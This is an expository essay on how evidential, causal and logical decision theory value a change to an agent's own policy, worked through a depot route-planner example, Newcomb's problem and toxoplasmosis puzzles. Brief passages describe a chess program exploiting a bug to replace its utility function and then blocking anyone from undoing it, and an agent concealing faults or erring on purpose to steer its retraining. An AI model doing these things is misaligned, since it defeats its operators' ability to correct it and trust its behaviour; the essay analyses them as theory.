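# Evidential, Causal and Logical Readings of an Agent's Value for a Change to Its Own Policy

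## What it means to ask how good a policy change would be

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Much of the theory treats the agent's way of choosing as fixed. But people take up and drop habits, organisations rewrite their procedures, and engineers retrain computer programs. An agent that foresees such a change in itself can ask how good things would be if it followed the new policy instead of the old one. This question about expected value has at least three meanings, and the answer can differ between them even when the agent's goal and beliefs are the same.

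A program plans routes for the vans of a single depot, and its goal is for parcels to arrive on time. It learns that its operators may retrain it to plan more cautiously, with slower roads and longer gaps between vans. Would the retraining be good by the program's present goal? If the operators retrain only after a run of accidents, and the program never sees the accident reports, then learning of the retraining is also evidence that the roads are bad. The program should expect fewer parcels on time for that reason alone. If the operators drew lots to decide on the retraining, it would not be evidence about the roads, and only the effects of slower driving would count. In a third case, forty other depots in the same city each run an identical copy of the program. If the computation they all share gave more cautious routes, all forty-one fleets would slow down together, and parcels might even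 arrive sooner because there would be fewer jams.

### Policies, utilities and values

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes after each possible history of observations and actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) represents it as a function from histories to actions. A program that learns can follow a single policy even as its behavior changes, because the policy already specifies what to do after every course of experience. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. A policy change replaces the whole rule, including the part that determines how the agent learns.

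A utility function assigns a number to each possible history, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she does not, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. Studying therefore has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

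For an agent that acts again and again, a value function does the same job. It gives the expected utility of following a policy π from a given history h onward. In the notation of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, slightly simplified:

V^π(h) = E[ u + γ · V^π(h, a, e) ], with a = π(h)

Here a is the action the policy picks, e is the observation that comes back, u is the utility of this step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value of a policy now is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of continuing with the same policy.

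The ambiguity is in the expectation E, which requires a probability for each observation e, supposing that the agent takes action a. For a chess program, this probability is clear enough, because the board reacts to moves and contains no other information about the program. Everitt, Leike and Hutter call such a model dualistic because it separates the agent from the world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, researchers normally assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that this assumption fails wherever predictors, other agents or institutions anticipate what the agent will do.

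*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives an everyday example of this failure. In a hypothetical experiment, a self-driving car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. Careful driving does better because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The manufacturer then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off, so journeys grow much longer and part of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effects of careful acts but not those of a policy of driving carefully, because other drivers respond to the policy as well as to the acts.

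In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that are part of the world they predict and so must predict their own actions too. When several AI systems come from one base model, or agents independently arrive at similar solutions to similar tasks, what one of them does is also evidence about what the others will do, even if no signal passes between them.

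### Conditioning and intervening

The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), if P(A) > 0. It measures how strongly the act supports the state as evidence, whether or not the act causes the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss makes heads on the next more probable, although the first toss does not influence the second.

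To represent what does something to what, one needs a causal graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Everitt, Leike and Hutter use a graph with three nodes: a hidden state s, an act a, and an outcome e. The hidden state is a fact that the agent cannot observe. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e, so the hidden state can influence both what the agent does and what it receives. The joint probability has one factor for each node:

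P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

Judea Pearl's do-operator represents setting a variable from outside. To compute probabilities under do(a), one fixes the act, deletes the factor P(a | s), and leaves everything else unchanged. In the causal graph, this means cutting the arrow that leads into a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter, but someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of either. How the meat cooks then depends on the new flame, but the gas level does not change. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) draws the same contrast with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on may not infer either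 from the fact that it is running.

On the three-node graph the two operations give two formulas for the probability of an outcome:

P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Conditioning and intervening both use P(e | s, a), the probability of outcome e given hidden state s and act a. They differ only in how they weight the hidden states. Conditioning uses P(s | a), the agent's belief about s after taking its own act into account as evidence, and intervening uses P(s), its belief without that evidence. If the act is not evidence about s, the weights are equal and both methods give the same answer. In the depot example, the hidden state is the run of accidents, the program's policy takes the place of the act, and the operators' rule for retraining is the arrow between them, which drawing lots removes.

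### Which utility function judges

Asking how good a policy change would be is easily confused with asking which goals to judge it by. The second question arises when a change alters what the agent wants, since its value may then differ under the old goals and the new ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a capable program that earns reward by winning at chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. The replacement is perfect according to the new function, and the only remaining task is to stop anyone from undoing it. But the program no longer has a reason to win at chess, so the change is a poor move when judged by the old function.

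They conclude that an agent's power to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will lead to and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard had reached a compatible result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he found that an agent which judges this way will not choose to modify its utility function. He cites Schmidhuber's analysis of the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Such a machine may change its utility function only if the change is "useful according to the present utility function".

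It is easy to get confused here partly because any change of policy can be described as a change of goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility when the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise. But choosing the utility function used to evaluate a change does not settle how to suppose the change comes about. The route planner evaluated the new policy by its present goal throughout, and its answer still varied with how it imagined that policy coming about. The comparison of evidential, causal and logical value therefore uses the current utility function throughout and varies only the supposition.

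The results on self-modification do not settle that second matter, because Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs are independent of its modifications. The next observation may depend on what the agent has done in the world, but never on which policy it has installed. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes cases where others respond to what the agent is disposed to do, such as other drivers who know the car's policy.

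### Changes the agent chooses and changes others impose

In the model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, the agent picks its own successor. Each action consists of something done in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy never changes. Their examples of self-modification include the Gödel machine, a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The rover may not have foreseen the damage, but its own action caused the change.

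Normally the operators, not the agent, decide on retraining, and the agent ends up with a new policy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter allow for this when they observe that an environment containing the agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that it takes different actions from the ones it planned.

Whether operators impose a change or the agent chooses it determines what the change is evidence of. When operators impose a change, the hidden state acts through their decision, so the change gives the agent evidence about what they know. When the agent chooses a change, any hidden state reflected in the choice must act through the agent's own deliberation, and the agent may have better information about what influenced that deliberation. Many cases mix the two. An agent may ask its operators for retraining, conceal the faults that would prompt it, or make errors on purpose to cause it. Such an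 agent has to value both the act it performs now and the policy it would follow if the operators respond.

### Two puzzles in numbers

Decision theorists have worked out the difference between conditioning and intervening mainly for single acts, and most of the discussion concerns two puzzles. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already predicted the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

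In the three-node graph, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. The arrow from the hidden state to the act needs explaining, because money in a closed box does not influence anyone's choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a variable for the agent's predisposition, which influences the choice and, through the predictor's guess, the content of the box. The three-node graph combines the predisposition, the guess and the content into one node.

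Everitt, Leike and Hutter calculate both values, counting a dollar as one unit of utility. If the agent conditions on taking one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it conditions on taking both, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Intervening on the choice does not change the probability that the box is full. If that probability is 0.5, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Whatever the probability, taking both boxes adds exactly $1,000. With these payoffs, conditioning favours one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

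Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem in more than fifty years. Everitt, Leike and Hutter cite a 2009 survey, with 931 responses, in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. They also argue that milder forms of the problem are common, as when an employer tries to judge whether a worker is trustworthy, and that artificial agents may face sharper forms because a predictor may be able to read their source code.

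In the second puzzle, which has no predictor, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and later makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter suppose that half the population carries the parasite, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy people would pet the kitten. They assign petting a value of 1 and the illness a value of −10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is 0.8 for someone who pets and 0.2 for someone who refrains. Conditioning on the action therefore gives petting a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and refraining a value of 0.2 × (−10) = −2. Intervening on the action leaves the probability of infection at 0.5 either way, so petting is worth −4 and refraining −5.

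This toxoplasmosis problem comes from Altair (2013), *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, where it replaces an older puzzle called the smoking lesion. In the older puzzle, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Altair replaced it because everybody now knows that smoking does cause cancer, which makes the puzzle harder to judge on its own terms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, 99% of people with the lesion develop cancer and 1% of people without it do; smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping death from cancer is worth 1,000,000. Altair also gives the exact condition under which an agent that conditions will choose the pleasure: the pleasure divided by the harm from the illness must exceed the gap between the two probabilities of illness. With the kitten, the ratio is 1/10 and the gap is 0.6, so petting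 would have to be worth more than 6 for the agent to choose it.

The two puzzles have the same structure on the three-node graph. In each, a hidden state determines a large payoff, the act is evidence about that state but doesn't affect it, and the agent can take a small sure gain. An agent that conditions on its act forgoes the gain in both puzzles, while one that intervenes on its act takes it in both. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless distinguish the puzzles, because the predictor guesses by modelling how the agent decides, whereas a lesion or a parasite models nothing. The three-node graph can't represent this difference.

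### Three readings

Policies bring a further complication, which Bell and colleagues illustrate with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may randomise and the predictor responds to the probabilities. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p. The opaque box then contains the large prize, worth 10, with probability p, and taking both boxes adds 5. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 10p and taking both has 10p + 5, so taking both is the better act at every p. The policy as a whole has an expected payoff of p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is greatest when the agent always takes one box. The rewards depend directly on the policy, but the model doesn't specify why. The policy might cause the prediction, the two might share a cause, or the predictor might be running a copy of the agent's procedure.

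The three readings treat such a link differently.

- The evidential value of a policy is the agent's expected utility conditional on the proposition that it follows the policy.
- The causal value of a policy is the agent's expected utility when an intervention sets the policy and leaves the causes of the policy as they were.
- The logical value of a policy is the agent's expected utility on the supposition that its decision procedure, wherever it runs, gives the outputs that the policy prescribes.

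The causal and logical readings both involve an intervention from outside, but they intervene on different things. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the difference with two players whose identical source code compiles into the same policy. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code on one player's machine and leaves the other player's policy unchanged. A logical intervention changes how that code compiles everywhere, so both policies change.

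## The evidential reading of a policy's value

An agent that takes the evidential reading values a policy by how good the news would be that it will follow that policy. Richard Jeffrey set out the decision theory behind this reading in *The Logic of Decision*, and Arif Ahmed has since defended it. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) summarizes the theory in one instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

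### The case for conditioning

Jeffrey assigned desirabilities to propositions of every kind, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Schwarz explains what follows from this in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook. Take a list of propositions S₁, …, Sₙ, exactly one of which is true. The desirability of any proposition A is then

U(A) = Σ_i U(A and S_i) · P(S_i | A)

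In the depot example, let A be the proposition that the program follows the cautious policy after retraining. Suppose cautious planning delivers 90% of parcels on time if the roads are good and 60% if they are bad. Suppose also that the program, on learning of the retraining, is 80% confident that the roads are bad. If utility is the percentage of parcels delivered on time, A has desirability 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66.

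Schwarz notes that even causal decision theorists tend to accept this averaging rule, but its right-hand side is the evidential value of A. Someone who accepts the rule and still rejects evidential decision theory must hold that a rational agent sometimes picks an act when a more desirable one is available, which looks odd. The rule applies equally to acts, the weather and other people's decisions, so an agent can use one scale for policies it might adopt and policies others might impose on it.

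Conditioning also uses everything the agent knows. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject the evidential theory but state its basic idea well. An agent estimating the utility of an act A should consider only worlds where it performs A, and the probability of a background fact K in those worlds is P(K | A). An agent that uses P(K) instead ignores its knowledge that A and K tend to go together. Ahmed argues that people's decisions are as open to outside influence as their digestion, and that only evidential decision theory fully accommodates this.

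Finally, an evidential agent doesn't need to know what causes what. This is an advantage because conditional probability has a short, clear definition, while philosophers have long found causation hard to define, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word from philosophy. Everitt, Leike and Hutter show that merging a model's hidden states into one leaves an evidential agent's decisions unchanged, as long as the probability of each action and observation given the preceding history stays the same. A causal agent's decisions may change, because they depend on which uncertainties the modeller put into the hidden state and which into the randomness of the environment, and there is no agreed general principle for dividing them. Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, accepts that causal relations exist but argues that beliefs about them have no special role in decisions. He describes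 his argument as consisting largely of "schemes for extracting money" from people who think they do.

### Why aren't you rich?

According to Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, the best-known argument for the evidential theory is about money. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Everyone can see this in advance, so proponents of the argument ask why causal decision theorists, who take both boxes, aren't rich if they are so smart.

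Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, took both boxes and replied that the one-boxers were "richly pre-rewarded", because the predictor put a million dollars in front of them before they chose. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops this reply with a parallel case. An observer fills the opaque box if and only if the player seems to have blue eyes. Each month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue grows far richer, but leaves $1,000 behind every time, and Green could not have done any better. Blue is richer because the observer rewards blue eyes. Wells holds that one-boxers likewise owe their wealth to a predictor who rewards whatever property of the brain goes with one-boxing.

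Ahmed concedes that, whatever the box contains, the agent would get more by taking both, but he thinks this is beside the point because paying attention to such facts foreseeably leaves people poorer. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) he also attacks the claim that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. In his example, Jones can press button M, which pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a neural pattern that always precedes a choice of M. If the chip detects the pattern, a man named Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones still had an opportunity to get a million, because he could have pressed M and Black had ensured that he could not press it without getting a million. The argument rests on a premise from the literature on free will,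 that Black can deprive Jones of an opportunity merely by standing ready to intervene. A causal theorist who rejects that premise can keep Lewis's reply.

In his blog post "Why ain'cha rich?", on Ahmed's book, Schwarz traces the dispute to what counts as the same choice. A fair comparison of two groups' winnings must compare people who face the same choice. Ahmed counts two choices as the same if the agents have the same information, in which case one-boxers win more. Schwarz counts them as the same if all the relevant facts outside the agents' control are the same, including the contents of the opaque box, in which case two-boxers always win $1,000 more. He sees no way to defend either criterion without assuming the theory it is supposed to support.

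Attempts to turn the argument against the evidential theory support his view. In a case by Frank Arntzenius that Schwarz retells, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether its bet will win. Given either announcement, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better to an evidential agent, so it always bets on them and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price reply that the case is subtly incoherent and that its averages are taken over the wrong population of acts. Wells built another case against the evidential theory, and Ahmed answered him in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) adds a case where agents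 choose at several times and evidential agents predictably do worse. He also remarks that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case that favours either one.

So the argument from riches only weakly supports conditioning on an act when the prediction has already been made. It is much stronger when the agent chooses its policy before the prediction. Schwarz notes that everyone agrees such an agent should make itself a one-boxer if it can, but in that case the policy causes the prediction, so a causal agent has the same reason to become a one-boxer.

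### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

All of this concerns single acts. For an agent that acts repeatedly, Everitt, Leike and Hutter found two ways to condition, which differ in how much of its own future behavior the agent treats as evidence. The action-evidential value of a policy uses only the next act:

V_act^π(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [ u(e) + V_act^π(h, a, e) ]

The policy-evidential value uses the next act and every later act that the policy prescribes:

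V_pol^π(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a, π_{t+1:m}) · [ u(e) + V_pol^π(h, a, e) ]

Here t is the current time step and m is the last step the agent cares about. As before, h is the history, a the action, e the observation that follows, u the agent's utility and π the policy. The agent's model of the world is μ, which includes probabilities for the agent's own actions. The expression π_{t+1:m} stands for the proposition that the agent's actions from step t + 1 to step m are the ones π prescribes. The sum runs over all observations. The last term is the value of continuing from the history extended by a and e with the action π prescribes there, and it is zero after step m. There is no discount factor because the agent's lifetime is finite.

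The two kinds of evidence are "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". The values based on them are equal when only one step remains. The policy-evidential value conditions on the whole policy, so it comes closer to measuring how good a policy change would be.

Both kinds of agent must also be time-consistent, meaning that after every history the policy prescribes the act with the highest value at that point. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent might plan to do something very improbable whenever it rains, so that conditioning on the plan makes rain improbable. Once it is raining, that act is usually not the best one available, and in those cases a time-consistent policy cannot prescribe it.

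### Sequential toxoplasmosis

The two values differ in a version of the kitten problem with an earlier stage. Half the population carries the parasite, and the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes any parasite. If it doesn't go, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately. As before, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, petting adds 1 to utility, and illness subtracts 10. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, so the remaining choice is between seeing the doctor, worth −4, and skipping the doctor and refusing any kitten.

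Whether the agent goes to the doctor is no evidence of infection in this model. An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor therefore expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and to meet a kitten with probability 0.6. If it meets one and refuses to pet it, the probability of infection falls to 1/21. The value of skipping the doctor is

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) = −30/7 ≈ −4.3

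This is worse than −4, so the agent goes to the doctor.

A policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on both of its acts, skipping the doctor and choosing "no" at the second step. Three kinds of history fit this policy:

- an infected agent meets a kitten and refuses it, with probability 1/100;
- an infected agent falls ill without meeting a kitten and then chooses "no", with probability 1/10;
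- a healthy agent meets a kitten and refuses it, with probability 1/5.

Their total probability is 31/100. Given the policy, then, the agent falls ill at once with probability 10/31 and meets a kitten with probability 21/31, and the value of skipping the doctor is

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (1/21) × (−10) = −110/31 ≈ −3.5

This is better than −4, so the agent skips the doctor. It takes its own readiness to refuse a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, although it has not yet met one.

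The numbers behind this explanation depend on a quirk of the model. An agent that is already ill has nothing left to decide, but the model still has it choose "yes" or "no" at the second step, each with probability 1/2. Conditioning on "no" therefore discards half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If an ill agent always chose "no", conditioning would keep all of these histories, with probability 1/5 instead of 1/10. The value of skipping the doctor would then be −210/41, or about −5.1, and this agent would see the doctor too. The choice flips when the probability that an ill agent chooses "no" passes about 0.62.

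The formula conditions on what the agent does, but most infected agents never get the chance to pet a kitten. An agent that conditioned on its disposition to refuse, whether or not a kitten ever turned up, would put the probability of infection at 0.2 and the value of skipping the doctor at −2, and it would skip the doctor for the reason given in the paper. So "conditional on the policy" can mean conditional on the acts the agent performs or on the rule it has, and the two can give different values when the rule covers situations that may never arise.

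### Paying not to know

In another of the authors' variants, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing in Newcomb's problem. Looking is free. There are six policies, and a predictor that is 99% accurate gives them these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
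| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 |

Looking and then taking one box has the joint highest policy-evidential value, but the agent could not stick to it. Once it has seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the content, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. An agent that looks will therefore take both. The policy-evidential agent foresees this and values looking at $11,000. The action-evidential agent does not count its later choice as evidence when it decides whether to look, so it values looking at $501,000. Both prefer to remain ignorant, take one box and expect $990,000. (They also turn down a costly contract that would bind them to take one box, since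 they expect to do that anyway.)

The aversion to looking can be expensive. Wells considers a 90% reliable predictor and an evidential agent that knows how it will choose later. The agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, because it expects $900,000 if it doesn't look and $101,000 if it does. This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the cost is negligible. Isaacs and Levinstein judge the agent less harshly, because it pays to keep its later self from making a choice that it now expects to regret, and it would commit itself to one box if it could. On their view, the problem is that it has no means of commitment. But for an agent that can be modified, avoiding information is a real drawback, because the information may be about whether its policy needs changing.

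### Policies the agent is sure it will not follow

Conditioning on a policy π means dividing by its probability. If the agent is certain that it will not follow π, that probability is zero and the policy's evidential value is undefined. This problem matters most for an agent that knows itself well. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that if an agent in a deterministic world has an accurate enough description of that world, every act except the one it will perform has probability zero, so it cannot compare that act with any alternative.

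Everitt, Leike and Hutter avoid this by requiring the model to be action-positive, which means that for every hidden state, and after every history possible given that state, each available act has a probability above zero. They acknowledge that this makes the agent's model inaccurate, because the agent follows a deterministic policy but must assign some probability to departing from it.

Tiny probabilities can also have a large effect on an action's value. Suppose an agent in the one-shot kitten problem is nearly certain to refrain, and its model gives petting a probability of 0.004 if it is infected and 0.001 if it is healthy. Petting would then raise the probability of infection to 0.8 and be worth −7, against about −5 for refraining. If the two probabilities were swapped, petting would lower the probability of infection to 0.2 and be worth −1, so the agent should pet the kitten. An agent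 that never pets kittens will gather no data that could show which model is right.

In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost sure to take an inferior act, and the small probability that it takes the best one comes entirely from the chance that cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have someone reset it, so it may rank the best act below the inferior one.

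The probabilities are even smaller for whole policies. If the agent gives each act a probability of at most 0.9, the probability that it follows a given policy for 1,000 steps is at most about 10⁻⁴⁶, and over an infinite lifetime it is typically zero. The definition of policy-evidential value therefore stops at a last step m.

### The tickle defence

In the original kitten problem, an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a self-aware agent would not do this. As Schwarz explains the argument, an agent in the smoking puzzle can feel its desire to smoke, the "tickle", and this desire is already evidence about the hidden state that causes cancer. Acting on the desire provides no further evidence, so introspection screens off the act from the hidden state: P(s | d, a) = P(s | d) for every act a, where d is the desire and s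 is the hidden state.

In the kitten example, suppose that 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel drawn to kittens, and that the parasite affects petting only through this feeling. An agent that notices the attraction has a 0.8 probability of infection whether or not it pets the kitten, so petting is worth −7 and refraining −8. An agent that notices no attraction has a 0.2 probability of infection, and if petting is still worth 1 to it, petting is worth −1 and refraining −2. Both agents should pet the kitten, as a causal agent would.

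The defence requires that the agent can observe whatever links the hidden state to its choice. If the parasite also influences the decision after the agent has examined its feelings, the act is still evidence of infection. Where the defence succeeds, it may apply too broadly. Eells thought it also applied to Newcomb's problem, where the prediction and the choice both depend on the agent's beliefs and desires. An evidential agent that can detect those would take both boxes and would no longer end up richer than a causal agent.

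In some cases no feeling could screen off the evidence that an act provides. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent with large investments that gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent sends it a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. When the message arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one, however well the agent knows its own desires. An evidential agent pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. On average, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million, including losses from scandals in which no message comes, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. So the policy of refusing has the higher evidential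 value until the message arrives, after which paying does.

Isaacs and Levinstein construct a case without a predictor. John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. He sits through two rounds, each with a flash of light, and forgets the first before the second. The light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is also red. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He sees red now and doesn't know which round it is. If he pays, this flash may be one that he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. With these probabilities, paying lowers his probability of torture from 0.9 to about 0.867, so an evidential agent pays. Yet people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. The evidence is John's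 choice itself, so no feeling he has before choosing can screen it off.

Introspection does little to remove the evidence that a policy change provides when others impose the change. The accident reports reach the depot's operators without passing through the program's desires, so even a program that knew itself perfectly could learn something about the roads from the retraining. Managing the news becomes a concern when the program can act to prevent or cause the retraining, and again when designers use conditional expectations to compensate an agent for a change.

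## The causal reading of a policy's value

An agent that takes the causal reading compares policies while holding fixed everything that the choice between them cannot affect. For the depot's route planner, this includes the state of the roads. Bad roads may lead the operators to retrain the program, but retraining does not change the roads. Suppose the program gives bad roads a probability of 0.3 before any news of retraining. The cautious policy delivers 90% of parcels on time on good roads and 60% on bad ones, so its causal value is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 90 = 81. Its evidential value was 66, because news of the retraining raised the probability of bad roads to 0.8.

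Now suppose the present policy delivers 88% of parcels on good roads and 50% on bad ones, and that learning there will be no retraining lowers the probability of bad roads to 0.1. Keeping the present policy then has an evidential value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 88 = 84.2, far above the cautious policy's 66. Yet the cautious policy delivers more parcels whether the roads are good or bad, and its causal value is higher, at 81 compared with 76.6 for the present policy.

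### The classic case

Lewis complained that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports the complaint with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows the best-informed advice without hearing it. An evidential agent acts against that advice. At the depot, an operator who had read the accident reports would be in the friend's position, and would recommend the cautious policy whatever the reports contained.

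The causal reading also avoids a problem with the evidential one, which can make an agent averse to information. A causal agent that can look into the opaque box for free is indifferent to looking, because it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a more general result by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

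The friend's argument works when one option is best in every possible state. In other cases the agent has to weigh the states, and causal theorists have proposed several ways to do it. In a letter to Lewis in 1972, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent did A, S would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published and developed the idea in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its utility as a means to the agent's goals. But the probabilities of the conditionals need not add up to 1 if the act is tossing a coin, because it may be neither true that the coin would land heads nor true that it would land tails.

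Brian Skyrms and Lewis therefore did without conditionals. They list the possible combinations K of facts that the agent cannot influence, and the possible combinations C of facts that it can. In Skyrms's version, the expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K and A) · u(C, K, A)

The act changes the probabilities of the facts in C, but the weights P(K) are the same for every act. For Lewis, each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now.

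James Joyce uses a third method, called imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the agent does not do A to the nearest worlds where it does. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses a watch to show how imaging differs from conditioning. Someone who learns that he owns a Rolex has evidence that he is rich, and conditioning captures this inference. Imaging captures the reasoning of someone considering buying one, who should expect to be poorer afterwards because a Rolex costs a lot.

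### Causal value over many steps

Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend the causal theory to an agent that acts repeatedly. Their sequential causal value is

V_cau^π(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, do(a)) · [ u(e) + V_cau^π(h, a, e) ]

and they show that the probability in it expands to

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The hidden state s serves as K. Its weight depends on the history so far but not on the act the agent is considering.

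One might expect the causal theory to split into an act version and a policy version, as the evidential theory did. Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that it does not. Suppose an intervention sets every act from step t to step m to the one that π prescribes, and write h_i for the history before step i. The probability of a particular series of observations is then

Σ_s μ(s | h) · Π_{i=t}^{m} μ(e_i | s, h_i, π(h_i))

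To predict only the next observation, one sums over all the later ones, starting with the last. Whatever came before, the probabilities of the possible values of e_m add up to 1, so that factor disappears. The same then happens to the factor for e_{m−1}, and so on back to e_{t+1}. What remains is

Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e_t | s, h, π(h)) = μ(e_t | h, do(π(h)))

which is the prediction from intervening on the next act alone.

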